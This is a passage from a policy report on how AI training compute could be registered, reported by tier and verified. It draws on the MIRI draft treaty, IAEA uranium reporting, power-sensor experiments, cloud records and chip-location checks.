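Even a perfect register would show only what the chips could do, and building one would be hard. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looks for AI equivalents of 24 tools that nuclear inspectors use. She rates the feasibility of a confidential inventory of all the hardware in a data centre as low for now, because it needs a central body with the power to demand it. She rates the feasibility of voluntary summaries of compute use as medium, because developers already publish documents about their models and might publish more to avoid regulation.

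One US bill would register models instead of chips. According to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, the National Institute of Standards and Technology would keep a public registry of frontier models, and a company would have to register a covered model before putting it on the market. Such a registry could show how many models are in the top tier, but it would need a separate entry for the compute behind them.

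### The MIRI draft agreement

The most detailed numbers come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US organisation that thinks superintelligent AI would probably cause human extinction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt the development of such AI. They acknowledge that the political will for it doesn't exist and call their numbers best guesses.

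The treaty would sort new training runs into three bands:

| Training compute | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Report in advance, then approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |

The treaty would prohibit further training above 10^23 FLOP for models that already existed when it took effect. Reports on the middle band would go to the treaty's technical body and include the training code, the data and an estimate of the total FLOP.

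Scher and colleagues chose these bands to stop dangerous training, and the bands would make poor statistical tiers. A government that used them for reporting would learn very little about the frontier, because the top band includes both OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, trained with about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, and Grok 4, which took about a hundred times as much.

The draft's definitions are more useful. The draft counts the operations a run performed or their equivalent in 16-bit operations, whichever is higher. If the conversion is proportional to the number of bits, as it is in TPP, the unit used in US export rules, 10^24 8-bit operations count as 10^24, while 10^24 32-bit operations count as 2 × 10^24. A developer therefore can't lower its figure by switching from 16-bit to 8-bit. The draft also defines an H100-equivalent as 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or the matching TPP.

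Each country would have 120 days to submit a register of every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025). The register would give the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the links between them. The country would have to update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips, at home or abroad. The technical body would have to approve each move.

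A cluster can cross the threshold by memory as well as by speed. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, so ten of the newer H200s, with 141 gigabytes each, would cross it, even though they would count as only ten H100-equivalents by speed. Broken and surplus chips would stay on the register until the technical body certified their destruction, giving officials a record of retired chips, which sales totals lack.

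Scher and colleagues matched the hardware threshold to the training bands. At 50% utilisation in 8-bit, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24. An unregistered cluster could therefore be used for a training run in the middle band, but a run above that band would be difficult. Most other proposals treat the size of clusters and the size of training runs separately.

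This register would cover large clusters better than small ones. Scher and colleagues think that data centres above 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide and that intelligence agencies could probably find those of around 10,000. They are unsure whether agencies could find those of around 1,000, and expect that clusters below 100 could be quite difficult to find. A series based on the register would therefore be most reliable in its top tier, and a rise in the reported number of small clusters might only mean that officials had found more of them.

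The draft also sketches milder steps that could come years before a ban. The US and China would exchange confidential reports each year on their most consequential AI systems, including the locations and capacities of data centres, and would notify each other before training runs above an agreed size. Other countries could begin to disclose how many of their data centres and large models exceeded agreed thresholds, eventually in a standard format. Of the proposals here, these disclosures come closest to a report by tier, but they would give only the numbers of models and data centres, without the compute in each tier.

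### Iran's uranium by enrichment level

Nuclear inspectors have long published both a total and its tiers. Enrichment raises the share of the isotope U-235 in uranium, to less than 5% for most power reactors and around 90% for weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, reports on Iran's stock of enriched uranium every quarter.

The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022), dated 10 November, estimated the total stock at 3,673.7 kg, which was 267.2 kg less than in the previous report. A reader who stopped there would have learned that Iran had 7% less enriched uranium. About nine-tenths of the stock was in the form of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that enrichment plants use, and the report breaks this part down by level:

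| Enriched up to | 21 August 2022 (kg) | 22 October 2022 (kg) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2,519.9 | 1,844.5 | −27% |
| 5% | 713.9 | 1,029.9 | +44% |
| 20% | 331.9 | 386.4 | +16% |
| 60% | 55.6 | 62.3 | +12% |
| All levels | 3,621.3 | 3,323.1 | −8% |

Iran's total stock of enriched uranium fell because the country was enriching more. The stock grew at every enrichment level except the lowest. The Institute for Science and International Security (2022), a US research group, explained that Iran had used much of its least enriched uranium as feed to make uranium enriched to nearly 5%.

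Several of the IAEA's practices would work well in compute reports. Its annex lists the amounts that entered and left the plants, so readers can check the totals. For the lowest level, the opening stock of 2,519.9 kg, minus 1,357.7 kg of feed, plus 580.0 kg of new production, comes to 1,742.2 kg, about 102 kg less than the closing stock. A footnote attributes the difference to gas that entered the process without being enriched further. A compute register could publish the same calculation for chips, listing the opening stock, new deliveries, retirements and closing stock.

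The IAEA also labels its units, reporting production in kilograms of gas and stocks in kilograms of uranium. When Iran produced 9.9 kg of gas enriched to 60%, its stock at that level grew by the 6.7 kg of uranium in the gas. An analyst who read the gas figure as uranium would overstate the growth by about half.

It also separates estimates from measurements. Since February 2021 the IAEA had been unable to verify the whole stock each quarter, so the totals above rely partly on what Iran told it. But on 24 October its inspectors verified 53 kg of the 60% uranium and 327 kg of the 20% uranium in storage, about 85% of the estimate for each. Readers can therefore see that the evidence for the most worrying material was fairly good.

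The comparison with compute fails in four important ways. Uranium enriched to 60% stays at 60% until someone processes it, whereas an operator can switch the same chips from serving customers to training a frontier model. Enriching uranium also uses up the feed, which is why the total fell, while a training run uses up time on the chips but leaves the stock of chips unchanged. Enrichment levels have a fixed physical meaning, whereas the model that 10^26 FLOP can train gets more capable every year. Lastly, a trained model is a file that its owner can easily copy, so even a full account of the compute would not show how many people had the model.

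### Two years of training runs

The figures in this illustration are invented. Developers in some country complete the following runs:

| | Largest run | Other large runs | Smaller runs | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | One of 5 × 10^26 | Three of 10^26 | Ten of 2 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^27 |
| Year 2 | One of 2 × 10^27 | Four of 5 × 10^26 | Twelve of 1.5 × 10^26 | 5.8 × 10^27 |

The total grows 5.8-fold. An official who wants to know what happened at the top can use a fixed tier, from 10^26 FLOP upwards, or a tier that covers every run within a factor of ten of the year's largest:

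| Measure | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs of 10^26 FLOP or more | 4 | 17 |
| Their share of total FLOP | 80% | 100% |
| Runs within tenfold of the largest | 4 | 5 |
| Their share of total FLOP | 80% | 69% |
| Lower boundary of the relative tier | 5 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^26 |

The fixed tier now has more than four times as many runs and accounts for all the compute. The relative tier has gained one run, and its share has fallen. A newspaper could truthfully report from the fixed tier that large-scale training had become far more common, or from the relative tier that the leading group had hardly grown and accounted for a smaller share of the compute.

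The two measures differ because of the twelve runs of 1.5 × 10^26. These runs are above the fixed threshold and larger than all but one of the runs from year 1, but they are too small to count as near the frontier in year 2. The fixed tier is better for tracking how many developers can now do what only a few could do last year. A regulator with enough staff to examine five models would use the relative tier.

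### What a comparable series needs

**Both kinds of boundary.** A series should therefore give the number of runs and their total FLOP for both a fixed tier and a relative one, and state the relative boundary in FLOP for each year. Better still, the authority could publish counts and totals in narrow fixed bands, perhaps two or three for each power of ten, so that readers could assemble roughly whatever tiers they wanted. The bands should be independent of legal thresholds, which legislators change for other reasons. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately for up to 30 days, and a series tied to it would jump each time.

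Each table should state its **unit and number format** and give the factor for converting each type of chip, so that later readers can reverse the conversion. For training runs, the authority also has to decide whether operations in different formats count equally. The Commission and the MIRI draft differ on this, so the same run could have two totals.

**Separate figures for use and capacity.** Suppose the developers in the illustration had one million H100-equivalents in year 1 and two million in year 2. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit, these could perform about 1.25 × 10^28 and 2.5 × 10^28 FLOP a year. The listed runs used 8% of that capacity in the first year and 23% in the second. A register of chips would show that capacity doubled, while a list of training runs would show that the compute used rose nearly sixfold. Comparing the two shows that most of the rise came from developers giving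 a larger share of their chips to these runs. The two accounts can also be checked against each other. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes that declared uses should ideally add up to all the computing that took place.

**The authority should restate earlier years when the rules change.** If it began counting private synthetic data in year 2, and this added a quarter to every run, the total for that year would be 7.25 × 10^27 FLOP. Growth would appear to be 7.25-fold compared with the old year 1 figure of 10^27. Restating year 1 as 1.25 × 10^27 brings growth back to 5.8-fold. Developers may not have kept the records needed to do this. If so, the authority could publish one year under both rules and use the ratio between the two totals to link the old and new parts of the series. It would need a separate ratio for each tier, because the largest runs may well use more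 synthetic data than the others.

Late information also calls for restating, and it can change a relative tier much more than a fixed one. If, in year 3, a company reveals another run from year 2, of 6 × 10^27 FLOP, the fixed tier for year 2 goes from 17 runs to 18. The relative boundary triples to 6 × 10^26, so the relative tier gains the new run but loses the four runs of 5 × 10^26, and shrinks from five runs to two. Little public information exists about the largest models of 2026, so a relative series that began now would probably need large revisions.

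### Secrecy, burden and gaming

Developers would object that compute figures help their rivals, who can use a run's size to estimate roughly what a model cost and how much of its quality came from better methods. The leading companies have mostly stopped publishing run sizes. Developers could instead report in confidence to an authority that publishes only totals. Scher and colleagues point out that the IAEA's staff have a duty to protect industrial secrets, yet the agency still publishes regular, detailed reports.

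That reply works less well for the top band. In year 2 of the illustration, only one run exceeds 10^27 FLOP, so the band's total would be the size of that run. Anyone could also calculate that size by multiplying the relative boundary by ten. Statistics offices often withhold a figure when only one or two firms are behind it, but doing so here would remove the number readers most want. Publishing the top band's total a year late might be a reasonable compromise. If the largest runs keep growing about fivefold a year, readers could infer less about a company's current plans from a year-old figure, and the authority would still have the new figure without the delay.

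Rounding also protects secrets, but it can distort totals and tier counts. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) reproduces guidance from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades developers on their openness, to report training compute to one significant figure. Rounded this way, the twelve runs of 1.5 × 10^26 would each become 2 × 10^26, raising the total by 10%. All twelve would also move up to the relative boundary, so the tier would have 17 runs instead of five. The authority should sort runs into tiers by their exact figures and round only what it publishes.

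The burden depends mostly on where the reporting line is. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* rates the feasibility of its breakdown as moderate to high, because frontier companies probably already track compute closely to control costs and plan their data centres. It expects the main difficulty to be deciding which category a job belongs to. The Commerce Department expected its 2024 proposal, which set the line at 10^20 operations per second, to affect no more than 15 companies. The MIRI draft's line for clusters is more than 6,000 times lower and would take in many universities and small firms. A line that low may make sense for a treaty meant to prevent any secret project, but it is unnecessary for a statistical series about the frontier. A sample survey could cover the lower tiers much more cheaply.

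Casper and colleagues want regulators to revisit thresholds and accounting standards regularly, for instance every quarter or every six months, so that the rules keep up with the technology. Each change to a counting rule would add to the burden of restating earlier figures, and a series whose rules changed twice a year would be hard to follow. Regulators could revise legal thresholds that often but change the statistical definitions less frequently.

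Casper and colleagues take the objection about gaming most seriously. They quote the economist Jón Danielsson's warning that any statistical relationship "will break down when used for policy purposes". Itemised lines partly protect against gaming, because work that a developer moves into an exempt category still appears in the report. Casper and colleagues also recommend separate thresholds for cost and compute. Human-written text is expensive but takes no compute, while model-generated text is cheap but takes a lot of compute, so a developer that swaps one for the other to get under one threshold may exceed the other.

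If the series triggered no legal duties, developers would have less reason to distort their figures, but also less reason to supply them. Krawec thinks some would report voluntarily to show that they take safety seriously. If reporting were voluntary, the totals could change because a company joined or dropped out. The authority would need to list the companies behind each year's figures and publish a second set of growth rates covering only companies that reported in both years.

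## Verification studies: how declared compute could be checked

Most of these reporting schemes, in force or proposed, start from figures that developers calculate themselves. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Samar Ansari's review of 20 ways to monitor and control AI chips, finds that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on self-reported compute. None has set up an independent technical way to check it. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, concludes that self-reporting doesn't replace outside oversight.

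An inspector would have to establish three things: that the declared figure for a training run is right, that the declared jobs account for all the computing on known clusters, and that nobody has a large cluster the authority doesn't know about. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, makes much the same division. Establishing one of these gives little assurance about the others. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) note in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that the IAEA's early inspections concentrated on individual facilities, and that the agency failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme.

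### Checking the figure for one run

Erben and colleagues start with a paperwork check, in which a developer estimates a run's compute both from its hardware and from the model, and the regulator compares the two estimates. They would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, so a gap that small is not evidence of it. For gaps in between, the regulator would have to ask for the inputs and use its judgement. If tiers are a factor of ten apart, an error could therefore be as wide as a whole tier before it counted as clear evidence.

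Electricity use gives a third estimate, and the EU's AI Act already requires developers to document it. Epoch AI's figure of 1,450 watts for an H100 and its share of the surrounding equipment allows a rough conversion. At 40% utilisation, a run of 10^25 FLOP needs:

10^25 FLOP / (10^15 FLOP/s × 0.40 × 3,600 s/h) ≈ 6.9 million chip-hours

6.9 million chip-hours × 1.45 kW ≈ 10 million kWh

A developer that reported 10^25 FLOP and 30 million kWh would have to explain why its chips ran at only about 13% utilisation. The explanation might be true, but the regulator would at least know what to ask. The check is stronger if the electricity figure comes from a utility company rather than the developer.

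Erben and colleagues accept that comparisons like these can't expose a developer that submits false but consistent figures. For a direct check, the regulator or a third party it trusts would need access to the hardware.

An inspector could also repeat part of the training. The developer would save copies of the model at intervals and record which data it used between them. The inspector would then choose an interval, rerun the training from the copy saved at its start, and check that the same data led to the next copy. Ansari describes an extension of this idea by Yonadav Shavit, in which software on the chips would log a fingerprint of each saved copy.

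Re-running 1% of a run of 10^25 FLOP would take 1,000 H100s about three days at 40% utilisation, so the computation is feasible. Security is harder, because the developer has to send its code and data to a data centre that both sides trust. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes this as difficult. Baker and colleagues add that researchers still need tests to detect code and data designed to defeat a partial re-run.

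### A balance for one cluster

A developer can report every declared run correctly and still leave one out. To find the omission, an inspector needs a balance like the one the IAEA draws up for uranium. The cluster of 100,000 H100s can perform 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation. Suppose its owner declares jobs that add up to 2.6 × 10^26:

| | FLOP | Share of capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity at 40% utilisation | 3.1 × 10^26 | 100% |
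| Declared jobs | 2.6 × 10^26 | 84% |
| Unexplained | 5 × 10^25 | 16% |

The 16% gap in the national total equals five runs of 10^25 FLOP, or one run larger than that of Llama 3.1 405B, but it is too small for a run of 10^26 FLOP. A regulator with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP could not accept this gap, though one concerned only with models above 10^26 FLOP could. As an error in the total alone, 16% would be tolerable, since the European Commission allows developers an error of up to 30% in their own estimates.

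The gap may have an innocent explanation. At full peak speed the cluster would perform 7.8 × 10^26 FLOP in the 90 days, so if its true utilisation was 33% instead of 40%, nothing is missing. Each percentage point of utilisation adds 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP. To rule out a single undeclared run of 10^25 FLOP, the inspector would have to know the average utilisation to within about 1.3 points, and developers' published figures range from under 20% to 56%. Baker and colleagues list as an open research problem how to work out the best utilisation a given job could reach on a given cluster and how much power it should draw.

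Counting chip-hours reduces the uncertainty. Scher and Thiergart describe a data centre that keeps a register of what its chips did, lets inspectors verify the entries, and shows that too few chip-hours remain for a prohibited run. The cluster has 216 million chip-hours in the 90 days. If the register accounts for all but 4 million of them, an undeclared run of 10^25 FLOP would have needed 69% utilisation at 16-bit speed, more than any of those developers reported. The inspector would have to allow for 8-bit training, which could take half the time, and add up the unexplained hours across all of an owner's clusters, because two clusters with 4 million each would have enough for a run of that size at ordinary utilisation.

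### Why tiers are harder to check than totals

Suppose instead that the owner declares the full 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP, and this exactly matches the total an inspector calculates from a full chip count and the electricity bill. The inspector could confirm the total and still publish a completely wrong table of tiers, because the same chips can do one very large training run, many smaller ones or no training at all.

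To assign compute to tiers, the inspector has to know whether each job was training or inference, which chips worked on it together, and whether separate jobs were parts of the same run. This information is only enough for tiers based on training compute. If the tiers are based on measured capability, someone also has to test the model and confirm that the declared run produced it.

### Cloud providers' records

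Heim and colleagues proposed in 2024 that cloud providers should do much of this checking, because they already have a good part of the evidence. A provider keeps records for billing and maintenance that show how many chips a customer had, how fast the links between them were and how long the customer used them. A customer that kept tens of thousands of closely linked chips for two months was probably training a large model. The provider can reach that conclusion, and estimate the compute, without reading the customer's code or data.

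A cloud provider can't tell from such records what data the customer trained on or whether they ran a particular safety test. Heim and colleagues think customers may eventually be able to prove such details without revealing anything else, but only after more research. For now, cloud records might place a job in a compute tier but not in a capability tier.

The proposal works best when the cloud company is independent of the developer. Google and Meta run much of their AI on their own machines. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to this internal use, but each company would then have an interest in what its own records showed. Other developers rent from several companies. Anthropic, for example, has used Amazon's data centres as well as the Colossus 1 site, so no single provider could account for all its compute.

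National borders also make verification harder. Erben and colleagues report that about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, where the EU would need other governments' help to demand records. They suggest a voluntary alternative, in which a developer asks its cloud provider for the data and submits them as proof. This seems a sensible start for a statistical series, since an honest developer would lose little by doing it. Avellar and Grunewald propose that outsiders audit how much computing capacity cloud companies provide to each customer. They rate such audits as moderately effective but novel, meaning that nobody yet uses them to verify export controls.

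### Power sensors and network taps

An inspector who doesn't trust the owner's records could attach a sensor to the hardware. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) describes an experiment that measured the power draw of a single Nvidia H200 from outside the chip. The researchers recorded 930 five-second samples while the chip ran 17 openly available language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. Their classifier separated training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen before. It could recognize training partly by the parameter update in each step. The researchers also tried four ways of disguising training as inference. In three of the four, a version of the detector built to resist disguises caught at least 99% of the training without having seen that disguise before.

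*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) comes closer to checking a declaration. The monitor is trained only on recordings of work the owner has declared, and raises an alarm when the chip does something else. It detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

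One false alarm is too few to estimate a reliable rate. But if each of 100,000 chips had a monitor that gave a false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would receive about 11,000 an hour. They would have to combine signals from many chips, which may be feasible because the chips in a large training run work in step. The monitor also needs a trustworthy recording to learn from. When the recording left out idle time, the alarm stayed on for nearly all of the chip's idle time, so an inspector would quickly notice the mistake. A corrupted recording is worse because the monitor can then miss hidden training without any sign that something is wrong.

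Ansari wrote in April 2026 that nobody had published false-alarm rates for detecting training from power use or systematically tested classifiers against deliberate evasion. These experiments have begun to do both, but only on single chips.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses readings that Nvidia's chips already supply, so it needs no extra equipment. Its test was fairly demanding, as 59 of the 93 training jobs were disguised as inference or as work unrelated to machine learning. But the readings pass through the owner's computers, and *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* warns that an owner could falsify them. The method would therefore work better for a cloud company monitoring its customers than for an inspector monitoring the company.

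Knowing that a chip is training doesn't reveal the size of the run. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) looks for a large run in the readings of a whole site's electricity meter. It models the site's power use as one dominant training run on top of many smaller training and fine-tuning jobs:

P(t) = P_main(t) + ΣP_small(t) + ΣP_fine-tuning(t)

It compares this with the same site when inference has replaced the dominant run. That is close to what a report on the top tier needs, since it separates a site with one huge run from a site that merely uses a lot of power. The smaller jobs obscure the large run because each has its own rhythm in the same frequency range. The comparison uses modelled loads, so the method still needs a trial on a working data centre.

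Inspectors could also monitor a data centre's connection to the outside world. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a design, not yet built, in which the inspectors' equipment would record the time and a hash of all traffic entering or leaving. A hash is a short code calculated from the data, and it changes if the data changes. The owner would later have to show, on request, that the declared jobs correspond to the recorded traffic. This would help detect undeclared work at a known site, but it would not show whether the declared jobs obeyed the rules.

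Hardware limits could leave inspectors less to check. Scher and Thiergart suggest putting chips in groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones to everything else. The slow links could carry text replies to customers, but not the large volumes of data that chips exchange when they train a model together. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology. Ansari doubts that such limits would remain useful for long, and cites research suggesting that large-scale training can now be done with a hundredth of the bandwidth. The limits might still work for a few years, but a treaty that depended on them would need regular revision.

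### Counting on the chip itself

The most direct evidence would come from a tamper-resistant meter inside each chip. The H100 already has counters for operations, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and a determined owner could probably get around them. Ansari describes a design by James Petrie in which up to 10,000 small security blocks would each hold an allowance of computing that runs down with use. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together the blocks would use at most 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors.

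Chip area therefore isn't the main obstacle. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such features, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them. Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic about a separate secure processor that companies could attach to existing chips, and think one version could be ready for use in under two years. The UN Scientific Advisory Board found no consensus on whether hardware checks could work between rival states. The most optimistic experts expected production at scale within two years for tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic thought it impossible.

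### Undeclared clusters

A sensor can only check a cluster that the inspector knows about. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators find others by keeping a map of large clusters and their owners, using public announcements, chip sellers' reports of big sales and the identity checks that cloud companies make on large customers.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses Epoch AI's data to estimate how complete such a map would be. Of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide (apparently measured in H100-equivalents, not physical chips), Epoch AI had located the sites of 15% and identified the owners of 15.7 million. Epoch AI was looking only for large sites, so a determined search would find more. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace most of the 4.5 million chips without identified owners, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. That is ten times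 the capacity of the cluster in the balance. Those chips would matter little if thousands of small firms each had a few hundred, but a single owner could use them to train a model larger than any publicly known.

Large sites are the easiest to find in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a search can find most sites above 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, unless someone has deliberately hidden them. Smaller sites are harder to identify because they use the same kinds of cooling equipment as hospitals and hotels. The evidence for this cut-off is thin. It comes from one analysis, whose classifier found every sampled site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below.

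If the cut-off is about right, a search from above is much more useful for checking the 10^26 FLOP tier than the 10^25 tier, which is the EU's threshold. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s would reach 10^25 FLOP in 29 days but would need 290 days to reach 10^26. Someone with a cluster too small to find could therefore pass the EU's threshold in a month or two, but would need most of a year to reach 10^26.

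Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than look for secret data centres. Chips come from a narrow supply chain, and better methods of distributed training could let many small sites work as one, which would make the size of each site less informative. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that only three companies make the high-speed memory that AI chips need, and only one makes the most advanced lithography machines. Tracking from the factory would miss chips that companies had already sold, but their share of the total would shrink quickly. If the world's stock tripled in the first year, as it did in 2025, two-thirds of it would be tracked by the end of that year.

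Inspectors would then check that the chips had stayed where the register placed them. Scher and Thiergart think visits to count chips and install cameras could begin immediately, given access. Inspectors could check a random sample of serial numbers instead of every chip. If 1% of the registered chips had gone missing, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.99^300). In a cluster of 100,000 chips, the missing 1,000 would take more than nine months to reach 10^25 FLOP.

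Visits are expensive, and inspectors can be fooled. Avellar and Grunewald cite a 2026 US indictment alleging that smugglers presented replicas in place of servers they had already shipped to China. They recommend checking that the equipment works, and suggest asking owners to send randomly chosen chips to a US embassy or similar office within a day or two. This would add little work for owners, because data centres already replace faulty chips. At one US centre with 1,056 chips, about 0.45% needed replacing each year.

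A trusted server could also check a chip's approximate location by sending it a message and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Developers have built a basic prototype for the H100, and Nvidia has confirmed that it is working on the technology. Avellar and Grunewald put the cost of a network of such servers at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, plus under $1 million for software. Ansari, citing the same earlier report as they do, gives less than $1 million over several years. Even the higher figure is small compared with the price of the chips. The Chip Security Act, a bill that would require location checks on exported chips, passed a House committee unanimously in March 2026.

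### The six layers and their readiness

Baker and colleagues combine many of these methods into six layers of verification. One uses security features in the chips, two use devices attached outside them (network taps, and sensors such as power meters), and three rely on people, through whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. They argue that a finished version of any layer could verify compliance by itself, so a failure in one need not defeat the whole system. Several of the layers are far from finished, however, and they expect that owners could get around the technical ones until research has advanced a good deal.

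The verification layers that rely on people are the most ready to use. An employee might know that a company had mislabelled a run or was using a second site. A power meter at the first site would show neither. EU law already protects people who report breaches of the AI Act. But nobody can predict how many insiders would come forward, and a tip is unlikely to include a FLOP figure precise enough to balance the compute accounts.

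| Method | What it could check | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing two estimates | Figure for a declared run | Usable now, but weak against fraud |
| Re-running part of the training | Figure for a declared run | Early research protocols |
| Cloud providers' records | Declared runs and use of rented clusters | Providers already collect the data |
| Power sensors on chips | Type of job on a known cluster | Laboratory tests on single chips |
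| Analysis of a whole site's power | Presence of one large run | Modelled |
| Hashes of network traffic | Undeclared jobs on a known site | On paper |
| Meters inside chips | Amount of computing | On paper, with no public prototype |
| On-site inspection | Number and location of chips | Established |
| Location by signal delay | Location of chips | Basic prototype |
| Satellite images | Undeclared clusters | Works for large sites |
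| Whistleblowers and interviews | All of these, in part | Established in other fields |

Ansari's ratings show the same imbalance. Ansari considers only one of the six verification methods in the taxonomy, physical inspection, ready to use, and the methods a treaty would need most are the least developed. The methods in use today are mostly good at counting and locating hardware, so they can check declared totals much better than breakdowns by tier.

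How good the methods need to be depends on who might cheat. Ansari distinguishes companies avoiding a rule, well-funded groups outside government, and states. To deter companies, the methods only have to make cheating cost more than complying. States could defeat almost any protection on a single chip, though doing so for thousands would be very hard. Ansari would accept hardware that shows signs of tampering afterwards. A statistical office that collects figures from 15 companies has a much easier task than a treaty body, and could check much of what they report using cloud records, electricity bills and occasional visits.

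### Confidentiality

Checking tiers puts more of a developer's confidential information at risk than counting chips does. An inspector who wants to confirm the size and purpose of a run may ask for job records, saved copies of the model or training data, any of which would be valuable to a rival. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that even a site's location or capacity might reveal other strategic information.

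When the work takes place, the developer keeps its data private and hands over only hashes, which are short codes computed from the data. If an inspector later selects a job to check, the developer has to produce data that match the hash, so it can't secretly rewrite its records. The board suggests running the check in neutral data centres that the parties would build and guard together.

Recent AI chips also offer confidential computing, which shields a job from other software on the machine and from the machine's owner. The two sides would approve the code in advance, and each would learn only the result. The board doesn't expect this to withstand every attack by a state. Ansari considers it better suited to limited tasks on one chip than to training runs that span a whole cluster.

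Sensors outside the chip can reveal more than intended, even though they seem less intrusive. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* cites a 2022 study in which researchers worked out the structure of a neural network from the magnetic field around a chip's power cable. A detailed power recording may therefore need as much protection as a job record. To limit what is revealed, a sealed device could analyse the readings on site and report only whether they matched the declaration.

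An auditor could do much the same job for a domestic report by tier. The auditor would see the cloud records and job logs under a duty of secrecy, then send the authority only the number of runs and the total FLOP in each band. Avellar and Grunewald want the US government to accredit independent auditors for chip exports, which it doesn't currently do. This arrangement would be much harder to set up between the United States and China, because each would need an auditor that the other trusted enough to let into its data centres.
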